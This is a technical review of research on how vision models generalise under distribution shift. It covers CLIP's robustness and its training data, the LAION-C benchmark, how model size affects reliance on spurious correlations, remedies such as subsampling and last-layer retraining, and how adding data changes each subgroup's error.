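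The reverse test kept the web images and removed nearly all the language. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on about 15 million Flickr images without their captions. They then labeled 1.7 million of the images by searching the captions for ImageNet category names, and trained the network on those. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

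Changing the captions at test time didn't explain the gain either, and contrastive training on ImageNet alone produced little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the training images. Captions still helped indirectly, because they let developers train on varied images without paying people to label them. Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to the greater diversity of web images. Their experiments show that the source of the images matters, but they compared few sources and did not vary diversity separately, so the role of diversity is less certain.

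Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, widened the comparison to six sources, with 5 million to 15 million images each. They trained CLIP models on each source and found that none was the most robust on every test:

- On sketches, models trained on images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock did best.
- On ObjectNet, images from the discussion site Reddit gave the most effective robustness.
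- On artworks and other renditions, Shutterstock and two collections from across the web did much better than the rest.
- On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced the same line.

Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a mix of 7.5 million Flickr images and 7.5 million from LAION, a large public collection of web images and their text. The models' effective robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images gave the same intermediate result, and changing the proportions shifted effective robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Adding data from a less suitable source can thus lower effective robustness on a particular test, even if it raises accuracy. The models and datasets were fairly small, but the results are evidence against the idea that any additional web data will improve robustness.

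The training method may matter more for rare categories than for unfamiliar sources. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that how common a category is in the training data affects CLIP's accuracy on it less than an ordinary classifier's. This effect on CLIP weakened further as the dataset grew. One reason is that CLIP compares only the captions in the current batch, so a rare category does not always compete with every common one. When the researchers trained ordinary classifiers on a changing random subset of categories, the classifiers' predictions also became less biased towards common categories.

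### Overlap with the test images

A data source may work best on a particular test because it contains images like those in the test. Radford and colleagues checked for the most direct form of this problem, copies of test images in CLIP's training data. Across 35 datasets, the median share of test images with a detected copy was 2.2%. The copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest estimated gain was 0.6 points. However, a model could also benefit from training images that resemble the test images but aren't copies.

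In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this by removing training images similar to the test images and retraining CLIP. They used an existing CLIP model to measure similarity in content and style. A CLIP model trained on LAION did better on test sketches that resembled its training images, recognising 35% of those with no close match and up to 69% of those with a near-copy.

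Their method used ImageNet as a reference:

1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that one.
3. Train a new CLIP model on the images that remain.

After this filtering, LAION was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. For the sketches, this meant removing 8.3 million of about 200 million training images, which lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP kept an advantage of roughly 30 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the size and diversity of the dataset had helped CLIP learn more general features.

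A year later, several of the same researchers reached a very different conclusion after removing a whole visual style from the training data (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images and several thousand test images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, with strict thresholds so that few images of the wrong kind got through. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million.

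They trained CLIP models on equally large sets with and without renditions, and tested them on benchmarks from which they had removed images of the wrong style:

| Training set of about 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Same, but 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

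Compared with training on the random sample, training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half and slightly raised accuracy on natural images. LAION-Natural also lacks the many ambiguous images in LAION, but the second row helps rule that out as the cause of the drop, because putting renditions back was enough to restore the accuracy.

On most of the rendition tests, models trained on natural images without renditions stayed at around 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on random LAION samples, even as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. More natural images did help a little, since a model trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

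The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because the two studies removed different images from the training data. The 2023 method would remove a sketch of a dog that closely resembled one in the test set, but leave sketches of cats, chairs and many other dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later checked the training set from which they had removed images similar to any of six test sets. By a strict count, at least 6.4% of it was still renditions, compared with 7.9% of the original, so the model could still learn how drawings represent objects from millions of examples. CLIP has to be trained on sketches to do well on test sketches, but they don't have to be near-copies of the test images.

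This finding does not apply to every unfamiliar test set. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and a set of difficult photographs, the models trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION data. The experiments removed drawings from the training data but kept photographs with unusual viewpoints or cluttered rooms. The models may therefore have done well because they learned general features, or because LAION-Natural contains many photographs like those in the tests.

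### A second in-distribution test

All these comparisons of effective robustness treat accuracy on ImageNet as ID accuracy. That makes sense for models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on Flickr images, using ImageNetV2 as the out-of-distribution test. The Flickr models looked more robust when ID accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was measured on a test set of Flickr images.

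A model does relatively poorly on an "ID" test that does not match its training data. This lowers the OOD accuracy predicted for it by the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, so its actual OOD accuracy looks impressive.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID tests, one for each training source:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(ID accuracy 1) + w₂ × logit(ID accuracy 2) + b.

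The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Like the probit transform, it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Fitting the formula to many models gives the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b, which define a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is the actual OOD accuracy minus the prediction from this plane.

When ImageNet was the only in-distribution (ID) test set, models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points across four shifted test sets. When a LAION test set was added, the average was zero. The two ID scores together also predicted out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy much better than the ImageNet score alone. On the renditions test set, the share of variation explained rose from 22% with the ImageNet score to 98% with both.

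The plane was fitted to these same models, which could make the result look better than it is. A stronger check used models left out of the fitting. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on renditions.

CLIP's higher accuracy on sketches is real, and a person who needs to classify sketches would still do much better with CLIP than with an ImageNet model. Shi and colleagues found that the advantage is about as large as one would expect from a model that is good at web images. The LAION test set probably includes some drawings, since LAION does, so adjusting for accuracy on it may partly adjust for skill with drawings. This explanation fits the results from LAION-Natural.

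The method requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which outsiders don't know for models with private data, including OpenAI's original CLIP. It also assumes that the two ID test sets resemble each other more than they resemble the OOD sets.

### LAION-C: distortions that the web lacks

Another approach is to test web-trained models on images that are unlikely to exist on the web. An older benchmark, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and similar flaws to photographs, but web images often have those flaws already. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six stranger distortions, each at five strengths:

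- **Mosaic:** small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image.
- **Glitched:** strips of the image shift sideways and the colours separate.
- **Vertical lines:** short, bent lines redraw the image.
- **Geometric shapes:** overlapping circles, squares and stars cover the object.
- **Stickers:** patches from other photographs cover it.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker.

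The task is to sort more than 130,000 distorted images into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For comparison, 19 people classified 11,400 of the images in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category.

| Model or person | Average accuracy | Mosaic | Glitched | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
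| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 97.2% |
| Large CLIP model from OpenAI | 57.8% | 52.6% | 68.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 84.4% |
| Smaller CLIP model, trained on LAION | 36.4% | 36.8% | 35.8% | 54.0% |
| EfficientNet-B3, trained on ImageNet only | 33.2% | 32.4% | 40.2% | 45.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
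| Best person on each distortion | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 53.1% |

The best models did better overall than the best people, which gives some support to the view that scale can bring more than wider coverage. The newest models in the comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 and have long been superseded, so we can infer little from their scores about what today's models can do.

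Web data alone did not guarantee a high score. The smaller CLIP model scored only about 3 points higher than EfficientNet-B3, which was trained only on ImageNet. A much larger CLIP model, also pretrained on LAION, scored 57.3%. This suggests more parameters help with these distortions, but the larger model also divides images into smaller pieces, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size.

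The models also seem to solve the task differently from people. Their mistakes overlapped only modestly with human mistakes. When patches covered almost all of the object, some models still classified the image correctly, probably from what remained of the background. Using the background helps on the benchmark, but it could also be what causes errors when an animal appears in an unusual place.

Even the best model got about a third of the images wrong. Missing information in the images cannot explain all of these errors because, as with drawings, training on the right kind of examples made a large difference. When Li and colleagues trained one large model on images with the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines.

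### What is "out-of-distribution" for a model trained on the web?

Sketches are clearly out-of-distribution for a model trained almost entirely on photographs, but not for one trained on LAION, which contains millions of drawings. The same sketch test set can therefore measure out-of-distribution generalization for the first model and in-distribution performance for the second.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a model's accuracy on two related test sets, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, regardless of what the model trained on. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the model is equally reliable on both, but it can't show whether the model would perform well on a third kind of image that its training data lacked.

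A stricter definition counts an image as OOD only if the training data contain nothing of its kind. To apply it, researchers need access to the data and must decide which images count as the same kind. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ask, for example, whether a photograph of a tattoo should count as a sketch. LAION-C makes the decision easier by using distortions that are very rare, but this also means that few users will ever encounter such images.

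Ordinary images can be missing from web data too. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, one of the oldest and easiest tests in machine learning. People get 99.75% right, and even a very simple classifier working directly from the pixels did better than CLIP. When the researchers searched CLIP's 400 million training images, they found almost none that resembled these digits.

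"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, concludes that the model does little to solve the underlying problem of poor generalisation. CLIP relies instead on a training set so large and varied that all data will be "effectively in-distribution", which the paper calls a naive assumption. Adding handwritten digits to the training set would probably have fixed CLIP's poor performance on them, but the developers would first have had to know that the digits were missing.

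## Do larger models rely less on spurious correlations?

Making a model larger does not reliably reduce its dependence on spurious correlations. In the best-known experiment, from 2020, larger models did much worse on the rare cases where the correlation fails. In later experiments, the effect of size ranged from clearly helpful to harmful, depending on the training method and the test. Several methods reduce this dependence without adding parameters, mostly by rebalancing the training data.

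### An experiment in which larger models did worse

Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on CelebA, which has few blond men, and on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training data, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can do well by looking only at the background, except on the few birds whose background doesn't match their type.

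Plain training gave high error on the worst group at every model size, so the researchers used a common remedy called reweighting. It multiplies the loss on each example by 1/p, where p is the share of the training data that belongs to the example's group, so that all groups count equally. In CelebA, each photo of a blond man gets about 48 times the weight of a photo of a man who isn't blond.

With reweighting, small models did fairly well on the rare groups, but larger ones did not:

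| Dataset | What the researchers varied | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width of the network, from 1 to 96 | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Number of features given to a simple classifier, from 1 to 10,000 | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average error still fell as the models grew. The largest models labelled every training photograph correctly, including all the blond men, but on new photographs they made the most mistakes on the groups rarest in training. They had apparently memorised the rare examples without learning anything that helped them label similar photographs.

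### Why a larger model may memorise the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues distinguish the spurious feature from the core feature, which is the one that really determines the label, such as the bird's shape. They explain the effect of size as follows:

1. A small model cannot fit every training example. If it relies on the background, it gets the exceptions wrong, and reweighting makes those mistakes expensive. It does better by using the bird.
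2. A large model can fit every example whichever feature it relies on, because it can memorise the examples that the feature gets wrong.
3. Many different solutions now have no training error. The training process tends to find one that requires little memorisation.
4. If there are few exceptions and the background is a clearer signal than the bird, relying on the background leaves less to memorise.
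5. What the model memorised about the training exceptions doesn't help it with new ones.

Reweighting loses its effect at the second step because the model no longer makes training mistakes that could be given extra weight. In the linear models that Sagawa and colleagues analysed, training leads to the same classifier with or without the weights.

The explanation requires two conditions. The correlation must hold for a large majority of the training examples, and the spurious feature must be informative compared with the core feature. The researchers measure the latter as a ratio of noise levels:

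r = (variance of the noise in the core features) / (variance of the noise in the spurious features).

They created artificial data to test both conditions. Each of the 3,000 training examples has 100 core features, which are noisy signals of the label, and 100 spurious features, which are noisy signals of an attribute that matches the label 90% of the time. The noise has a variance of 100 in the core features and 1 in the spurious ones, so r is 100.

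A model that relies on the spurious features gets nearly all of the 2,700 ordinary examples right and has to memorise about 300 exceptions. The core features are so noisy that even a model that used them optimally would get about 16% of the examples wrong and have to memorise roughly 480. Relying on the spurious features therefore requires less memorisation. If the attribute matched the label only half the time, there would be 1,500 exceptions, and relying on the core features would require less memorisation.

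When the spurious attribute matched the label 90% of the time, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 55%. When it matched half the time, large models had lower worst-group error than any small model. Increasing model size also stopped raising worst-group error when the researchers replaced the signal in the spurious features with noise.

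They also proved a version of the result for a linear model with extra noise features that it can use for memorising. The amount the model must memorise grows with the number of exceptions to the correlation if it relies on the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole training set if it relies on the core feature. With enough noise features, worst-group error is at least two-thirds, which is worse than guessing. Without any, it can be below a quarter. The proof assumes that the correlation holds for at least 2,000 in every 2,001 examples, so it shows that the mechanism can occur but not how common it is.

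### Plain training and pretrained models

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about size in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They used plain training, which minimises the average loss, because developers often don't know which groups their data contain. They varied the width and depth of several kinds of network, starting from either random or pretrained weights.

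Increasing model size did not raise worst-group error, and in some cases lowered it. On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a pretrained ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error by about 18%. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "not" are a misleading clue. On CelebA, size made no significant difference. Models trained from scratch got neither better nor worse with size.

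Differences in setup can explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. Sagawa and colleagues used reweighting, which gave their small models a low worst-group error that their larger models lost. Pham and colleagues used plain training, which doesn't give small models this advantage, so increasing model size could not remove it. They also trained their models until they got nearly all the training data right, so even the smaller ones could already memorise the exceptions.

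The source of the extra parameters matters too. A larger pretrained network can contain better features, learned from many more images. The 2020 Waterbirds experiment kept the same pretrained network and increased only the number of random combinations of its outputs, which gave the classifier more room to memorise but no new information about birds.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that larger pretrained models generally perform better on their worst group, but only with suitable class balancing. Class balancing uses equal numbers of examples from each class, such as as many blond people as people with other hair colours. It doesn't require recording the spurious attribute.

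The right kind of balancing depends on which group is rare. In CelebA, discarding photographs of people who aren't blond raises the share of blond men and improves accuracy on them. In Waterbirds, discarding landbirds also discards some of the few landbirds over water, and accuracy on the worst group falls.

The alternative is to keep all the data and train on the rarer class more often, or give it more weight. On CelebA and a dataset of online comments, both methods raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it collapsed as training continued. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted to the few examples that were repeated. More compute caused this collapse, with the parameters and data unchanged. Stopping training early appeared to prevent it.

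### 194 vision-language models

The memorisation mechanism applies to models trained on a task's own training set. Zero-shot models like CLIP are not trained on that set, so any spurious correlations they rely on come from web data. The largest study of these models, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion images.

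Besides ImageNet and CelebA, they used UrbanCars, a set of artificial images with two misleading clues instead of one. Each image shows a car and another object pasted onto a background. The model has to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as pickups. The misleading clues are the background, which is a city or the countryside, and the object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Combining car type, background and object gives eight subgroups. In one of them, country cars appear in a city next to an urban object, so both clues point to the wrong answer.

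Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by size and by accuracy, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

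ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

The correlation for parameters depended partly on the wording of the captions. With the usual 80 ImageNet caption templates, it rose to 0.19 on UrbanCars, which is still weak. The correlation for data size rose to 0.49.

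In UrbanCars, model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on images where both clues agreed with the car, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. For data size, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54, respectively. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. But the correlation with model size is still slightly positive when both clues conflict, so these figures don't show that larger models generally do worse on those images.

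The matched comparisons seem to show more harm. Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models that differed in size but shared a family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the pieces into which a model divides an image). They compared every pair within each set, 26 in all:

| Test | Average change with the larger model | Pairs where it did better | Pairs where it did worse |
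|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.6 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | −0.6 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | −4.2 points | 12 | 13 |

Larger models lose 4.2 points on UrbanCars on average, but accuracy does not fall steadily with size. In one set of models trained on the same 2 billion web images, accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then to 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grew. Most of the average loss comes from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, whose nine pairs lose about 15 points on average. The other 17 pairs gain about 1.5. The pairs also overlap, since each set of three or four models supplies several of them. Size seems to have an erratic effect on UrbanCars, whereas it almost always helps on ImageNet.

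The evidence on data quantity is stronger than the evidence on data curation. Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on an unfiltered web crawl of similar size averaged 54.1%. They attribute the 25-point difference to curation alone, but the averages cover models with different designs.

Other pairs of datasets show no such advantage on UrbanCars. Models trained on DataComp-1B, which is filtered, and on CommonPool-1B, which isn't, both averaged 62.0%. On CelebA, however, the DataComp-1B models averaged 81.1% and the CommonPool-1B models 52.7%. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, which is also curated, averaged 49.7% on UrbanCars, below the CommonPool-1B models. These averages also combine models with different designs. In seven comparisons that held the model family, resolution and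 patch size fixed, Sarridis and colleagues found that larger and curated datasets tended to do better. Even so, a filter that improves general accuracy may leave a particular spurious correlation in place.

Pasted images let researchers control the clues, but they look unlike most photographs. In tests with real images, *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing pictures of an object from pictures that contained only a misleading clue. However, the cause of errors is harder to identify with real photographs. The CounterAnimal dataset contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal on common and uncommon backgrounds, and *SwordBench* (2026) describes a significant drop in CLIP's accuracy on the uncommon ones. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes this drop to differences in viewpoint and in the animal's size in the picture, and to confusion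 between similar species, rather than to the background.

### Models of up to 109 billion parameters

The study of 194 models included none above 3.6 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, February 2026) compared four families of larger vision-language models, with 4 billion to 109 billion parameters. These models give written answers to questions about images. Most of the datasets concern groups of people, but one is Waterbirds.

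They concluded that switching to another model family improved fairness more than choosing a larger model did. One of their main measures is the difference in accuracy between two groups, averaged over five datasets. In the LLaVA family, this gap grew from 3.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter model to 7.3 points in the 34-billion-parameter model, even though average accuracy rose.

For spurious correlations, however, this measure can mislead. Suppose that half the birds on each background are waterbirds. A model that looks only at the background would be right about half the birds over land and half the birds over water, so the gap between backgrounds would be zero. A better test is to compare accuracy on the *same kind of bird* over land and over water. Tan and colleagues also report results from which this difference, averaged over the two kinds of bird, follows directly:

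| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on Waterbirds | Gap between backgrounds, in points | Gap for the same kind of bird, in points | Same gap, from open descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 billion | 77.2% | 3.2 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 13 billion | 79.5% | 6.8 | 34.5 | 18.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 34 billion | 87.0% | 11.4 | 19.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 91.7% | 2.0 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
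| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 91.6% | 2.3 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion | 92.4% | 2.3 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 75.6% | 26.4 | 38.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 92.2% | 0.4 | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 90.8% | 3.6 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 billion | 75.4% | 27.6 | 34.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 90 billion | 77.6% | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 88.6% | 5.8 | 10.6 | 7.1 |

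By this better measure, the larger models in every family relied less on the background when they had to choose between the two answers. Model family still mattered a lot. The smallest Qwen model had a gap of 9.8 points, while a Llama model with more than ten times as many parameters had a gap of 28.5 points.

The last column comes from a different test, in which the models described the bird freely and the researchers searched the descriptions for words such as "gull" or "waterfowl". The gap for the smallest Gemma model fell from 38.4 to 6.7 points, and larger models no longer had a consistent advantage. The small model could evidently recognise most of the birds, but the original way of asking made it rely on the background. Larger models may therefore have seemed less reliant on the background partly because they handle that kind of question better.

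All four families date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for today's models.

### What works without a larger model

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation led them to discard most of the training data. Their method, called subsampling, randomly removes examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. On CelebA, this left only 3.4% of the training photographs. A large model trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model with reweighting, and the two models had about the same average error.

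Subsampling works where reweighting fails because it removes the majority examples that a model using the core feature would have to memorise. Once the groups were equal in size, larger models also did better on the worst group. The same increase in parameters can therefore help or harm, depending on how balanced the groups are. But subsampling requires a group label for every training example, and it discards data the model could have learned from.

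Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps all the data but changes the training objective, giving more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Pham and colleagues found that it generally beat plain training on the worst group. Like reweighting, though, it does little for a network that can fit all its training data unless the developer also applies strong regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. In the Waterbirds tests by Tan and colleagues, group DRO left a gap of 32.7 points for the same kind of bird, compared with 33.5 for well-tuned plain training.

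In the same tests, last-layer retraining reduced that gap to 2.2 points. This method takes an ordinary trained network, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains a new last layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

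Its success suggests that the network had already learned to recognise the bird, but that its final layer gave too much weight to the background. A larger network would not necessarily correct this weighting, because the training data favoured it.

Researchers had also reported gains from retraining the final layer on data that seemed as unbalanced as the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the gains disappear when the group proportions exactly match those of the original set. Versions of the method that need no group labels work because they indirectly improve the balance between groups, for instance by giving more weight to examples on which the original network performed poorly.

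Developers can also correct large models after pretraining. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters on images that contained an object's usual surroundings but not the object. The model wrongly reported the object in 56–65% of them. Further training to weaken the association between objects and their surroundings reduced this to about 12–23% without making the model larger.

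These successes may not carry over to all subgroup failures. Tan and colleagues found that many methods improved results on Waterbirds but did not reliably beat well-tuned standard training on datasets about people. They warn that a link between birds and backgrounds may be easier to correct for than differences between social groups.

Generative classifiers reverse the usual way of learning a task. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x), and can stop improving once the background gives it the right answer. A generative classifier learns what images with each label look like, p(x | y). To do that well, it has to represent the bird as well as the background. It classifies a new image by choosing the label that maximises

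p(x | y) × p(y),

where p(y) is how common the label is.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two approaches on five benchmarks. They trained all the models from scratch and used no information about the spurious attributes:

| Test | Plain training | Best of three other methods | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
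| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images, later years, worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Online comments, worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The improvement on Waterbirds is very large, but the result is still below the 93.1% from last-layer retraining, which used pretraining and group labels. On the online comments, accuracy for the worst group rose, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, so other groups did considerably worse.

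Model size could partly explain the image results, because the generative models had 395 million parameters and the standard ResNet-50 only 26 million. Li and colleagues tried ordinary networks up to ResNet-152 on Waterbirds and found no improvement, but even that network is much smaller than the generative model. The text experiment is more convincing because both classifiers had the same design and number of parameters. The generative classifier scored 61.4% on the worst group and the ordinary one 35.7%.

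They also measured how strongly each example changed the model during training. In the ordinary text classifier, the influence of the majority examples soon faded almost to nothing, presumably because the spurious feature already gave the right answer. In the generative classifier, both majority and minority examples kept influencing the model throughout training.

The advantage depends on the core feature being a consistent signal. In a simplified setting with artificial data, the generative method ignored the spurious feature almost completely when the core feature had little noise. With four times as much spread in the core feature, it did worse than the ordinary method, both on average and on the worst group. Generative classifiers also take a lot of computation to use, since they have to evaluate every possible label separately. For images, each evaluation requires many passes through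 the network, and Li and colleagues say this currently takes too much computation to be practical.

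## How does adding data change the error of each subgroup?

Adding data usually lowers a subgroup's error, but the size of the gain depends on which group the data comes from. A model may need a group's own examples to do well on that group, or it may learn almost as much from other groups' examples. A group's error can rise if the added data comes from a poorly matched source, or if the group is rare and a quality filter discards most of its examples.

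### A formula for one group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, give a formula for the error of a single group g:

error of g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ.

The training set has n examples in all, and n_g of them come from the group. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs:

- **σ** sets how much of the error only the group's own examples can remove.
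- **τ** sets how much of it examples from any group can remove.
- **p and q** set how fast these two parts shrink. If p is 0.5, four times as many examples from the group halve its part.
- **δ** is the floor, the error that remains however much data the developers add.

A simple linear model shows most clearly why a group's error has two shrinking parts. Suppose each feature has the same effect in two groups, but the groups have different baselines. Every example helps estimate the shared effects, while only a group's own examples help estimate its baseline.

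In a hypothetical example, a group supplies 1,000 of 20,000 training examples (5%), and p and q are both 0.5. The group's error is 35%, of which 20 percentage points depend on the amount of data from the group, 10 depend on the total amount of data, and 5 remain however much data is added.

| Change to the training data | Examples from the group | All examples | Error in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
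| None | 1,000 | 20,000 | 35.0% |
| Double everyone else's data | 1,000 | 39,000 | 32.2% |
| Double only the group's data | 2,000 | 21,000 | 28.9% |
| Double all the data | 2,000 | 40,000 | 26.2% |
| Add 20,000 examples from the group | 21,000 | 40,000 | 16.4% |

Doubling all the data takes 20,000 new examples and lowers the group's error by 8.8 points. Doubling only the group's data takes 1,000 new examples and lowers its error by 6.1 points, about 70% of the reduction with a twentieth of the examples. Developers who collect more data from the same source keep every group's share fixed, so they need more examples for each point of improvement than if they added data only for the group.

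This comparison depends on the invented split between 20 points and 10. The 1,000 examples would help as much as the 20,000 if all the reducible error depended on the group's own data, but no more than 1,000 examples from anyone else if none of it did.

Rolf and colleagues also asked which mix gives the lowest *average* error when the size of the training set is fixed. If p is the same for every group, the best share for group g is

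(γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all groups,

where γ_g is the group's share of the population. With equal σ and a p of 0.5, a group that makes up 5% of the population should supply about 12% of the training data. Error falls fastest over a group's first examples, so a small group's next example is worth more than a large group's. Even a developer who cares only about the average should therefore over-represent small groups under these assumptions.

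Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five real datasets and found that p often differed between groups. On photographs of animals and vehicles, τ was close to zero, so each group's error depended almost entirely on its own examples. On book reviews, online-course records and census data, τ was larger than σ and q was larger than p for every group, which suggests that the total amount of data mattered more than the amount from each group.

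The fitted values are also unstable. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each one to recommend a mix of two genres for a new set of 40,000 reviews. The recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. On average, the recommended mixes still gave the worse-off genre a lower error than equal shares or population shares did, without raising the overall error.

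### When more data hurts

According to the formula, more data can never raise a group's error, because the two parts that depend on the amount of data can only shrink. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in a collection of skin images from several sources. Of the 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from a single source, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. Leaving out that source raised the AUC on images from the other sources from 0.890 to 0.905. AUC here is the probability that the model gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

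Merging sources can also create a spurious correlation that neither source had on its own. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then retrained them with X-rays from a second hospital added. They tested the networks on both hospitals and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups, the patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's X-rays lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included that hospital.

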